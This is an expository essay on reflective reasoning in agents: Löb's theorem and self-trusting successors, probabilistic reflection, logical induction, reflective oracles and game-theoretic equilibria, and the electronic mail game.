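Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but it makes it hard for an agent to approve its own replacement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 for "tiling agents", which approve successors of their own design. Suppose an agent acts only when its proof system T proves that the action will achieve its goal. It is considering a successor that uses the same rule and proof system but will have more information. The agent can't list the successor's future actions and knows only that the successor will have a proof for each one. So it has to prove "if T proves that this action achieves the goal, then it does" for actions whose proofs it hasn't seen.

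By Löb's theorem, an agent's proof system T can prove "if T proves that this action achieves the goal, then it does" only if T already proves that the action achieves the goal. The agent must therefore check every action itself or give its successor a weaker proof system. For example, an agent that uses arithmetic plus an axiom that arithmetic proves only truths can approve a successor that uses plain arithmetic. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that arithmetic and the axioms before it prove only truths, can approve ten generations of successors, each with one axiom fewer. The last one has only plain arithmetic and can't approve a successor that uses the same system.

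### Endless chains of proof systems

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an endless chain of systems, each of which proves that the next is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. But the systems in this chain prove falsehoods. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem that this is unavoidable if the systems include standard arithmetic. Such systems can be true only of "nonstandard" numbers, which include infinitely large ones in addition to 0, 1, 2 and so on.

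The paradox in the title shows what goes wrong. A button needs pressing once, at any time. Each agent in an endless line presses the button unless that agent can prove that a later one will.

1. The first agent considers the second. If the second agent's system proves that someone later will press the button, then someone will, because that system is sound.
2. If the second agent's system doesn't prove this, the second agent will press the button itself.
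3. Either way, someone after the first agent will press the button, so the first agent doesn't.
4. Every other agent reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

If the line is finite, the last agent has nobody to rely on and presses the button.

A weaker kind of trust avoids the falsehoods. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a sequence of systems, each consisting of arithmetic and one extra axiom. The nth system's axiom is "if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then system n + 1 is consistent". Arithmetic can check any particular n, so if set theory is consistent, each system proves that the next one is consistent. But arithmetic can't prove that no n encodes such a proof, because it can't prove that set theory is consistent.

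Consistency is enough for goals whose failure would show up after a finite time, such as "do not destroy the world". If a successor proved that an action would never destroy the world, and the action destroyed it at time t, a calculation up to time t would contradict the proof. But no finite amount of waiting can refute "someone will eventually press the button", so consistency doesn't justify trusting a proof of that. Each system is also slightly weaker than the one before, although Fallenstein shows that from some point on they all have the same strength by a standard measure.

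### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing proof with probability in 2013. They started from Alfred Tarski's related theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. A language that could do so would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions two standard responses. One is to discuss each language's truths in a richer language, and the other is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. The four researchers instead let the language describe its own probabilities.

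Let P(φ) be the system's probability for the sentence φ. The probabilities must be coherent, and the axioms must have probability 1. The language also has a symbol for P, so the system can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Probabilistic reflection requires that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Unlike van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, this one concerns present probabilities, not future ones.

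Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is below 1/2". If P(G) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(G) is below 1/2, which is G itself, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 0.6, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every other value above or below 1/2, so P(G) must be 1/2.

If the scheme used "at most" instead of "less than", we could set both a and b to 1/2. The system would then assign probability 1 to P(G) being exactly 1/2, and hence to G being false, so P(G) would be 0 rather than 1/2. With strict inequalities, the system assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, or between any closer limits around 1/2, but not to the exact value. It assigns probability 1/2 to P(G) being very slightly below 1/2, which is consistent with P(G) = 1/2. For a threshold of 30%, as Yudkowsky explains in *Reflection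 in Probabilistic Logic*, the system assigns a 30% chance to P(G) being slightly under 0.3.

This depends on the difference between being certain of a bound for each particular error size and being certain that all the bounds hold together. For every fixed x > 0, the system is certain that P(G) is within x of 1/2. But "P(G) is within x of 1/2 for every x > 0" means that P(G) equals 1/2, which makes G false. The system gives "G is false" a probability of only 1/2, so it can't give this general statement a higher probability.

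A sentence can even have probability 1 and be false. If G is instead "my probability for G is below 1", the same argument forces P(G) to be 1, so G is false. Theories of truth face a similar trade-off. According to *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022), one well-known theory lacks factivity, the principle that a sentence holds if it is true in the theory's sense. Another lacks necessitation, the rule that if a sentence is provable in the theory, so is the statement that it is true.

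### Why such probabilities exist

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* outlines the existence proof in the 2013 paper. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which is related to the Brouwer theorem used to set prices in logical induction.

1. Let C be the set of all coherent assignments that give the axioms probability 1. Each assignment is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per sentence. C is nonempty, compact and convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.
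2. For an assignment P in C, collect every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b". Let f(P) be the set of assignments in C that give all these statements probability 1.
3. f(P) is nonempty and convex.
4. Suppose that assignments Pₙ approach P, assignments Qₙ approach Q, and each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ). If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large n. So Qₙ eventually gives that statement probability 1, and Q does too. This means that Q is in f(P). The step needs strict inequalities, because a sequence can approach the boundary of an interval from outside.
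5. By Kakutani's theorem, some P is in its own f(P). This P gives probability 1 to every such true statement about itself, as reflection requires.

No program can compute P, because P is coherent over all the statements of arithmetic. When Yudkowsky announced the result, he noted that it didn't yet solve the problem of successors. Solving that would take a computable version and a worked example of an agent that uses it to modify itself.

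### Löb's theorem with a margin of error

A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would say that if a system proves "if Q is at least 90% probable, then Q", it also proves Q. The same should hold for any other level above zero. If this were true, probability would be no better than proof for trusting a successor. The ordinary proof relies on three rules about provability, which have natural counterparts for probability:

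- If the system proves A, it also proves that A has a probability as close to 1 as one likes.
- If A has probability at least p, the system is as close to certain as one likes that A has probability at least p − f, where f is any positive number.
- If "A implies B" has probability at least 1 − a, and A has probability at least 1 − b, then B has probability at least 1 − a − b.

The slack f is there because reflection never gives certainty about an exact value. For example, suppose the system proves "if Q is at least 90% probable, then Q", and let f be 0.001.

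1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is at least 95% probable, then Q".
2. Suppose L is at least 95.1% probable. By the second rule, the system is almost certain that L is at least 95% probable.
3. L and "L is at least 95% probable" together imply Q. By the third rule, the doubts about them add up to only slightly more than 4.9%, so Q is at least 90% probable.
4. By assumption, Q is then true. So the system has proved "if L is at least 95.1% probable, then Q".

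If f were zero, step 2 could start from 95%, and step 4 would prove L itself. By the first rule, L would then be at least 95% probable, and Q would follow. With f = 0.001, the proof doesn't cover the case where L's probability is between 95% and 95.1%. Reducing f to a billionth narrows this gap but doesn't close it.

The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem has counterexamples, so no other proof of it can work. Let Q be "1 = 2". The system can disprove Q, and if it can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that Q is less than 90% probable. An if-then statement with a false first half is true, so the system can prove "if Q is at least 90% probable, then Q". If the theorem held, the system would then also prove that 1 = 2.

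Löb's theorem is therefore abrupt in the amount of slack. This is the failure that undid the usual argument for cooperation between FairBots, but for tiling agents it is good news, because any positive slack, however small, removes the obstacle. (The counterexample leaves open a version in which the first half is "Q has a probability above zero". The system can prove that the probability of 1 = 2 is below any given positive number, but not that it is zero.)

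Removing the obstacle isn't enough to establish trust, however. The counterexample gives the system a reason to accept "if 1 = 2 is probable, then 1 = 2", but an agent choosing a successor needs the corresponding statement about actions that might actually achieve its goal.

### What the system can't believe about itself

A system that satisfies reflection can't be certain that it does. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that a coherent system that satisfies the reflection scheme must give probability zero to the statement R, "my probabilities are coherent and satisfy the reflection scheme". One way to see this is to suppose that P(R) is positive and let G be the sentence "P(G and R) < P(R)".

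1. Suppose G and R are both true. By R, the system is certain of the inequality that G states, so it is certain of G. But then P(G and R) equals P(R), which contradicts G.
2. The system can follow this argument, so it gives "G and R" a probability of zero.
3. Since P(R) is positive, P(G and R) really is below P(R). By reflection, the system is certain of this inequality, so it is certain of G.
4. P(G and R) therefore equals P(R), which is positive. This contradicts step 2.

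So even 1% confidence in R is too much. The hope described in the post was to start with a small positive probability for R and gain more self-knowledge by repeatedly conditioning on it, but this result rules that out.

A weaker principle with a fixed margin of error might help. In the comments on the post, one participant proposes that if P(φ) is between a and b, the system is certain that P(φ) is between a − ε and b + ε. Another shows that a still weaker version, which replaces certainty with a probability above 1 − ε, follows from reflection for any single sentence and interval. But the system would also need to accept the principle for all sentences and intervals at once, and the second participant recalls an argument of Christiano's that this is impossible for small enough ε. The comments include a sketch of that argument, with a warning that it may rule out only a slightly stronger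 principle, so they leave open whether a system can accept a general statement of its own approximate accuracy.

### Procrastination and other bad decisions

Probabilities don't prevent procrastination either. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that Christiano's system fails the button problem, and shows a similar failure in a simpler setting. Suppose each agent must press the button if it thinks there is any chance that no later agent will, and may otherwise do as it likes. Let qᵢ be the probability that agent i or a later one presses it. If qᵢ were below 1, then qᵢ₊₁ would be too, since it covers fewer agents. Agent i would then have to press the button, which would make qᵢ equal to 1. So every qᵢ must be 1, but this doesn't require any particular agent to press the button, and each agent can be certain that a later one will even if none ever does.

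The post mentions a possible solution, suggested by Fallenstein, in which actions far enough in the future can have only a small effect on utility. Suppose pressing the button n steps from now is worth γⁿ, with γ below 1. Pressing it now is worth 1, and waiting is worth at most γ. The agents can't keep overestimating the value of waiting in a self-consistent way, because the overestimates would have to grow by a factor of 1/γ at each step and would eventually exceed the largest possible reward. An agent presses at once if its error about the value of waiting is less than 1 − γ. That limit is 0.01 when γ = 0.99, but only 0.0001 when γ = 0.9999.

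Discounting also implies that a wonderful civilization that lasts for some finite time is almost as good as one that lasts forever. The post's author is unsure whether to accept this. One commenter questions whether the paradox matters, since many ways of reasoning fail in infinite situations and such situations seem unlikely to arise.

An agent can also go wrong in a finite decision. In a comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a reader considers a sentence G that is true exactly when the agent's probability for G is below 0.1. By reflection, P(G) is 0.1. Option A pays $10 if G is false, and option B always pays $5, so A looks worth $9. But the scheme appears to allow an agent that is certain it will choose B and believes that G would probably be true if it chose A. This agent takes the $5 even though its unconditional probabilities satisfy reflection, because reflection places almost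 no limit on probabilities conditional on an action that the agent is certain not to take.

### Errors along a chain of successors

In the probabilistic version of Löb's proof, each further layer of "the system is almost certain that…" adds some slack. If every layer adds 0.001, the total reaches 1 after 1,000 layers, and the result no longer guarantees anything. But each layer's slack can be as small as one likes. If the first layer adds 0.0005 and each later layer adds half as much as the one before, the total stays below 0.001 however many layers there are.

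This arithmetic doesn't prove that an endless chain of agents can trust one another. Each agent would also have to establish that the errors shrink in this way, and the system can't in general infer a statement about every x at once from "the error is below x" for each individual x. Real systems may also have a minimum error rate. If each of a billion self-modifications has the same independent chance of causing a failure, that chance must be about 10⁻¹¹ or less for a 99% chance of no failures.

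*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes a tiling proof that assumes the agent knows which action will be best in future. If that knowledge is off by ε, the conclusion that no self-modification is better than leaving itself alone weakens by only ε. This is encouraging for a single decision about self-modification, though losses could still add up over many. According to the post, the error also has to shrink through learning, or it remains a permanent obstacle. And since a modification can change what the agent later observes, the bound must hold across all the observations that might result.

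### Does a fallible prover make the problem irrelevant?

Any real theorem prover has some chance of making a mistake, if only because of faulty hardware. One objection to this research is that even a tiny chance of error undermines both the Löbian obstacle and the proposed solutions, so neither matters for real AI systems.

Defenders of the research grant that a real agent would have to reason with probabilities. They say the problems might disappear in that setting, but nobody has good reason to be confident that they will. Agents will probably also use deductive logic to analyse each other's source code, even if they need probabilities to account for processor errors. The critic suggests attaching a probability to each statement that an agent accepts from another, and periodically asking for a full proof to keep the accumulated doubt from getting too large.

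Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove, but the agent can still be 99.9% confident in a prover with a good record. Replacing proof with probability doesn't remove the procrastination paradox, though, in which an agent keeps putting off a task because it trusts its future self to do it. Probabilistic reflection avoids the Löbian obstacle in theory by allowing a margin of error that can be as small as one likes. Real hardware has a fixed error rate, so an engineer can't infer from that margin how reliable a chain of real provers would be.

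### How logical inductors trust their future beliefs

Logical induction, which came three years after probabilistic reflection, is a computable alternative to it. Its probabilities are coherent only in the limit, so a program can calculate them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns its own current probabilities up to small errors. If the nth sentence is "my probability for this sentence on day n is below 1/2", the inductor's probability for it on day n approaches 1/2 as n grows.

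"Logical Induction" also proves a self-trust theorem about the agent's later probabilities. Let φₙ be a sentence that the agent considers on day n, and let f(n) be a later day, such as day 2ⁿ. Roughly, conditional on its probability for φₙ on day f(n) being above p, the agent's present probability for φₙ is at least p, with an error that vanishes as n grows. This is an approximate form of van Fraassen's reflection principle. It lets the agent rely on conclusions it hasn't reached yet, without knowing the reasoning behind them.

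The theorem has to let "above p" become true gradually, over a small range of width δ, because a sharp threshold leads to a conflict. Suppose φₙ says "my price for this sentence on day f(n) will be below 1/2". If the agent supposes that the price will be above 1/2, it should conclude that φₙ is false and give it probability 0, but self-trust would require at least 1/2. With δ = 0.01, a price of 0.5001 counts as above 1/2 with a weight of only 1%. Since the later price of φₙ will be extremely close to 1/2, the supposition carries almost no weight and the conflict disappears.

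Like the other guarantees for logical inductors, this one has no general deadline. It also says little about unlikely future beliefs. In exact form, the theorem compares two products:

Eₙ[φₙ is true × later price is above p] ≥ p × Eₙ[later price is above p] − error,

where Eₙ is the agent's expectation on day n. If the agent sees only a 0.001 chance that the later price will be above 0.9, an error of 0.0009 is enough to make the inequality hold whatever the agent believes about φₙ in that case.

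The theorem covers only beliefs, in the form of the same algorithm's later prices. It doesn't cover actions. It also doesn't cover a redesigned successor, so an agent choosing a replacement with different code would need a further argument that the new code deserves the same trust.

Logical inductors also can't become certain that their axioms are consistent. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "the axioms lead to no contradiction with a proof of at most g(n) characters" approaches $1 as n grows. But if the axioms are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency, so the price of "the axioms are consistent", which has no limit on proof length, converges to a value below $1.

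## Reflective oracles and approximate equilibria

A logical inductor can learn to predict its own later prices, but an agent may also have to predict other agents that are trying to predict it. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins $1 if the choices match, and the second wins $1 if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing time and access to each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

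Even perfect prediction wouldn't help two deterministic programs. If the first chooses heads, the second will choose tails, so the first should have chosen tails, and so on. The simulating programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma avoid this regress by sometimes cooperating without running a simulation, at a small loss. Classical game theory lets players randomize. If both flip fair coins, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

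Classical game theory starts from a complete list of players and treats them as separate from the rest of the environment. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) showed in *Reflective Oracles* how programs can reach a Nash equilibrium while treating their opponents as an ordinary part of the environment.

### A program that does the opposite

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability above p?" The program may flip coins, and it may also consult the oracle. For programs that always output 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

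- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is always yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the answer is always no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random with any odds.

Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

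1. If x is below 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer yes, so x is 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If x is above 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability below 1/2. The oracle must then always answer no, so x is 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. If x is 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the third rule lets the oracle answer at random.

The only consistent answer is therefore a fair coin flip. If M's query uses a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time, and M outputs 1 the other 30%. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle satisfies the rules for every program at once. They used an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which also shows that there are probabilities that satisfy probabilistic reflection.

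### From oracles to Nash equilibria

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions whose expected utilities, u₀ and u₁, lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program E that simulates both actions and outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. If u₁ is 0.8 and u₀ is 0.6, for example, the probability is 0.6. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The simulation may contain other agents of the same kind, but each makes only one call to the oracle, so there is no endless loop.

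Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the strategies of several such agents form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules on the questions they ask. They also proved that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one the agents play. In the comments on *Topological truth predicates*, an earlier version of the idea, Fallenstein (2014) adds that these agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike FairBots, they evaluate each action while holding the opponent's behaviour fixed.

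### The grain of truth problem

The agents above know the game and each other's programs. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know the game but have to learn each other's strategies by playing it repeatedly. Each player starts with a prior over strategies, updates it by Bayes's rule and maximizes expected reward. Kalai and Lehrer said that a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. They showed that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, play eventually comes close to an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy.

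The condition is hard to meet because the players' own best responses must be among the strategies they consider. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one small class that meets it contains, for each t, the strategy "cooperate until round t or until the opponent defects, then defect forever". Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response also has this form. But if we add Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class. A Bayesian player usually needs more computing power than the strategies it is reasoning about, and two players can't each have more computing power than the other.

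Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, solved this with a much larger class, made up of every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. This includes all computable strategies. If a program sometimes runs forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one of the possible outputs. The class also contains a weighted mixture of all its members and a best response to that mixture, so two equally powerful Bayesian agents can each give positive probability to the other's true strategy.

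A grain of truth doesn't guarantee that players approach an equilibrium if they don't know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play Matching Pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always playing heads. But each agent starts out nearly certain that departing from its pattern will bring zero reward forever, so neither experiments. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this trap. From time to time, they draw one possible environment at random from their current beliefs and act for a while as would be optimal in it. Leike and colleagues showed that for every ε > 0, the probability that each such agent is within ε of its best response approaches 1 over time.

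*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends the construction to oracles with more than two possible outputs. The convergence result for Thompson sampling covers any computable extensive-form game, meaning one in which players move and receive information over time. The paper also gives the first full proof that Bayesian players who use a reflective oracle meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in known repeated games.

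These results still depend on some exact assumptions. Dean Foster and Peyton Young pointed out in 2001 that rational players in Matching Pennies randomize only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected value. If one adds a small random amount from a continuous distribution to each payoff, exact ties have probability zero and the players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow perturbations by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

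All the players must also share one oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people, except perhaps those who share a culture. Suppose two drivers meet on a road, and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. Both keep left if they consult one reflective oracle, and right if they consult another. If each consults a different oracle, they collide, even though each oracle is perfectly accurate about programs that consult it.

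### Why even a rough version is uncomputable

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers, even roughly. Suppose a program could estimate the probability that the oracle answers yes to any question, to within 1/3. We could then write a program T that estimates this probability for the question "does T output 1 with probability above 1/2?" and outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. T is deterministic, so it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, and the oracle must answer yes or no with certainty. If the oracle answers yes, the estimate is at least 2/3 and T outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. If it answers no, the estimate is at most 1/3 and T outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes.

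The earlier program M causes no contradiction because it receives only a single random answer. T would know the odds behind the answer.

In the hope of finding a computable oracle, we can require it to be right only when the true probability differs from the threshold by more than ε. Call such an oracle ε-reflective. When M asks about itself and does the opposite of the answer, an oracle with ε = 0.01 may answer yes with any probability from 49% to 51%. Paul Christiano described a similar device in a comment on Fallenstein's post. It outputs a number within 1/n of the probability that a program outputs 1, and comparing that number with p gives an ε-reflective oracle with ε = 1/n.

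For the agents above, a small ε causes only a small loss. The probability that E outputs 1 differs from 1/2 by half the difference between u₁ and u₀, so the oracle is always right if the utilities differ by more than 2ε. An agent that chooses the worse action therefore loses at most 2ε. The agents play a 2ε-equilibrium, even by the stricter standard that every action an agent might play must be within 2ε of its best one. With more than two actions, the errors can add up. If an agent compares ten actions one after another, keeping the winner each time, it makes nine comparisons and can lose up to 18ε. In a knockout tournament, each action needs to win at most four comparisons, so the agent can lose at most 8ε.

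But even with this relaxation, no program can compute an ε-reflective oracle for all programs when ε is below 1/2. The probability that T outputs 1 is either 0 or 1, so it differs from 1/2 by more than ε, and the same contradiction follows as before.

Limiting the programs' running time does help. A post titled *resource limited reflective oracles* describes a computable version that answers questions only about programs that finish quickly enough. To cause a contradiction, T would have to compute the oracle's odds within the time limit. If T needs longer, the oracle doesn't have to be right about T.

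### Guesses that converge without a deadline

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce an endless series of guesses for each answer that converges to the right one, although the program can't tell when a guess is close. Their method works as follows:

1. List all possible questions in a fixed order.
2. At stage k, consider tables that give the chance of a yes for the first k questions, as multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. They call such a table a k-partial oracle.
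3. Test a table by running each program in those questions for at most k steps, using the table for its calls to the oracle. The table fails if these short runs already show that one of its answers is wrong.
4. If a table passes, look for a table at stage k + 1 that also passes and changes the earlier entries by at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. If there isn't one, go back and try another table.

If we round the first k entries of a true reflective oracle to the nearest multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, each entry changes by at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, and the resulting table always passes. So at every stage at least one table passes, and a table that fails can't be within that distance of any reflective oracle. But a table that passes can still be wrong. If one of the programs runs for a million steps and then outputs 1, a table can give the wrong answer about it and still pass until k reaches a million.

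Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search can return to it only finitely many times and eventually settles on one infinite series of tables. From stage k onwards, the changes within that series add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ, so the tenth table is within 0.001 of the final answers. But there are about 10³⁰ possible tables at stage 10, and an error in the current one may not show up until a much later stage.

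We also can't write a program that computes a stage after which every answer is within 1/3 of its final value. If we could, we could run the search to that stage and read off the answers, which would give the rough estimates that T rules out. Wyeth and colleagues use a similar search for oracles with more than two outputs, and add tests to ensure that the answers about different outputs fit a single probability distribution. Both papers correctly say that their results can be approximated arbitrarily closely, but nobody running the search can bound the error in its current table.

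### When an approximate equilibrium is far from every exact one

A table that passes the test comes close to satisfying the oracle's rules, but it may not be near any oracle that satisfies them exactly. Approximate Nash equilibria have the same problem. In the following game, the first player chooses a row and the second a column, and each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

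| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.01, 1 | 0.91, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0.9, 1 |

Up always pays the first player 0.01 more than Down, and the second player's best reply to Up is Left. The only exact equilibrium is therefore Up and Left, where the first player earns 0.01. But Down and Right is a 0.01-equilibrium, because the first player could gain only 0.01 by switching and the second could gain nothing. Both players' actions there differ from those in the exact equilibrium, and the first player earns 0.9.

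By Anderson's "almost implies near" principle, a small enough ε rules this out for any one game. Here, the first player can choose Down with a probability of at most 100ε. An observer can read the required precision straight from the table, since the relevant gap is 0.01. In larger games the gap can be far smaller than any number in the payoffs. The following game has only payoffs of 0 and 1:

1. Two players play Matching Pennies, so in equilibrium each plays heads with probability 1/2.
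2. A third player, Ann, also chooses heads or tails, and her partner Bob bets either on Ann or on the first pair. A bet on Ann pays him 1 if she plays heads, and a bet on the pair pays him 1 if both of them play heads. Ann earns 1 if she plays tails when Bob bets on her, or heads when he bets on the pair.
3. If Ann played heads more often than the pair both do, Bob would always bet on her, so she would always play tails. If she played heads less often, he would always bet on the pair, so she would always play heads. Both cases are contradictory, so Ann plays heads with probability exactly 1/4.
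4. A second Ann, with her own Bob, also plays heads with probability 1/4. A new Ann whose Bob can bet on these two plays heads with probability 1/16. Each further round squares the probability again.
5. The last player chooses between nothing and a free ticket that pays 1 if the final Ann plays heads.

In every exact equilibrium, the last player takes the ticket. If ε is at least the ticket's expected value, there is also an ε-equilibrium in which the last player refuses it and everyone else plays as before. The table shows how quickly that value shrinks.

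| Squarings | Players | Expected value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 21 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 | 41 | 6 × 10⁻³⁰⁹ |

With 41 players, ε must have more than 300 zeros after the decimal point to rule out the wrong choice. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that an ε this small can be necessary with only three players if they have enough actions.

### How hard each kind of equilibrium is to find

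Finding an ε-equilibrium is a different computational problem from finding strategies near an exact equilibrium. The first problem belongs to a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution that one can find by following a path through a network, but the path may be exponentially long. In the 2000s, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, and separately Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, showed that computing equilibria is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for these problems and doubt that one exists. For two players and a fixed ε, a method by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is faster. With n actions per player, it takes about n^(c log n) steps, where c depends on ε. This number grows faster than any polynomial in n but much more slowly than an exponential.

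With two players and whole-number payoffs, at least one exact equilibrium has probabilities that are fractions of manageable length, and finding such an equilibrium is also in PPAD. With three players, all the equilibria may involve irrational numbers, so an algorithm can only approximate them. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that getting near an exact equilibrium is then at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether a sum such as √a + √b + √c exceeds a given whole number. The two sides can be extremely close, and nobody knows whether a reasonable number of digits is always enough to separate them. The difficulty remains even if we want only one of the probabilities, to within any fixed error below 1/2. So it can be very hard to tell whether a player in an exact equilibrium almost always or almost never takes a certain action.

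The same difference applies to oracles. Answers that are ε-reflective guarantee only an approximate equilibrium, while answers close to those of a truly reflective oracle give strategies close to an exact equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues also showed how to turn a set of n oracle questions into a game. If the programs in those questions each call the oracle at most B times, and only about the same n questions, the game has n(2B + 1) players, and any exact equilibrium gives a valid set of answers. An algorithm for finding exact equilibria would therefore also find these small oracles. For example, ten questions with up to three calls each give a game with 70 players.

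## When rationality is almost common knowledge

Players looking for an equilibrium have to know which game they are playing. Game theorists usually assume that the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

Aumann gave an equivalent definition in 1976, based on a set of possible states of the world. The set starts with the true state and every state that either of two people can't rule out. It then expands to include every state that either person couldn't rule out if one of those were the true state, and so on until there are no more to add. A fact is common knowledge between them if it is true in every state in the set, so it isn't common knowledge if it is false in even one, even if reaching that state takes a thousand improbable steps.

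### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that the far end of such a chain can determine what rational players do. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz) gives a version in which two players, Nora and Omar, each decide whether to attack or wait. If both attack, each gets θ. A player who attacks alone gets θ − 1, and a player who waits gets 0.

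θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only Nora sees which. If it is 0.4, her computer emails Omar's, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of going missing, which ends the exchange. On average the computers send 100 messages. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and received, and decides.

If θ = 0.4 were common knowledge, both could attack in equilibrium and get 0.4 each. In the email game neither ever attacks:

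1. If θ is −0.4, Nora waits, because attacking would lose her at least 0.4.
2. If Omar receives nothing, either θ is −0.4 or the first email went missing. The first explanation is 100 times as likely as the second, so he waits.
3. Suppose θ is 0.4 but Nora gets no reply. Either her email went missing (a 1% chance) or it arrived and Omar's reply went missing (0.99%). So there is a 50.25% chance that Omar received nothing and is waiting. Attacking pays only if she is at least 60% sure that he will attack, so she waits.
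4. Suppose Omar received one email and nothing after his reply. By the same calculation, there is a 50.25% chance that his reply went missing and that Nora is waiting as in step 3, so he waits too.
5. The argument repeats for every later message.

After 100 messages, both players know that θ is 0.4, both know that both know it, and so on for roughly 100 levels, yet they act as if no message had arrived. With a loss rate of one in a million, the average exchange would be a million messages long, but a player whose message went unanswered would still think the message had probably been lost. The result therefore changes abruptly when the loss rate reaches zero.

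It also depends on the payoffs. If the good value of θ were 0.6, a player would need to be only 40% sure that the other would attack. There would then be an equilibrium in which Nora attacks whenever θ is 0.6 and Omar attacks whenever he has received at least one email.

### Any rationalizable action can become the only one

The argument above first eliminates an action that is bad whatever the other player does, then actions that are bad once that one is eliminated, and so on. The actions that survive every round are rationalizable. When θ = 0.4 is common knowledge, attacking and waiting are both rationalizable.

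The emails made waiting the only rationalizable action, but Weinstein and Yildiz also give a version in which everyone attacks. They replace −0.4 with 1.2, a value at which attacking is best whatever the other player does, and let each message go missing with probability 1/2. A player whose message goes unanswered then thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it went missing. This is above the required 60%, so attacking spreads up the chain just as waiting did. Two people who have exchanged 100 emails about θ being 0.4 will attack in this game and wait in the original, even though their beliefs in the two games differ only about 100 levels up.

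The structure theorem extends this to all games with finitely many players and actions. If an action is rationalizable for a player in a model with finitely many possible states of knowledge, then for every k there are beliefs that almost match the player's at the first k levels but make that action the only rationalizable one. Further small changes to these beliefs don't alter the result. The theorem requires every action to be strictly best under some payoffs that the model allows.

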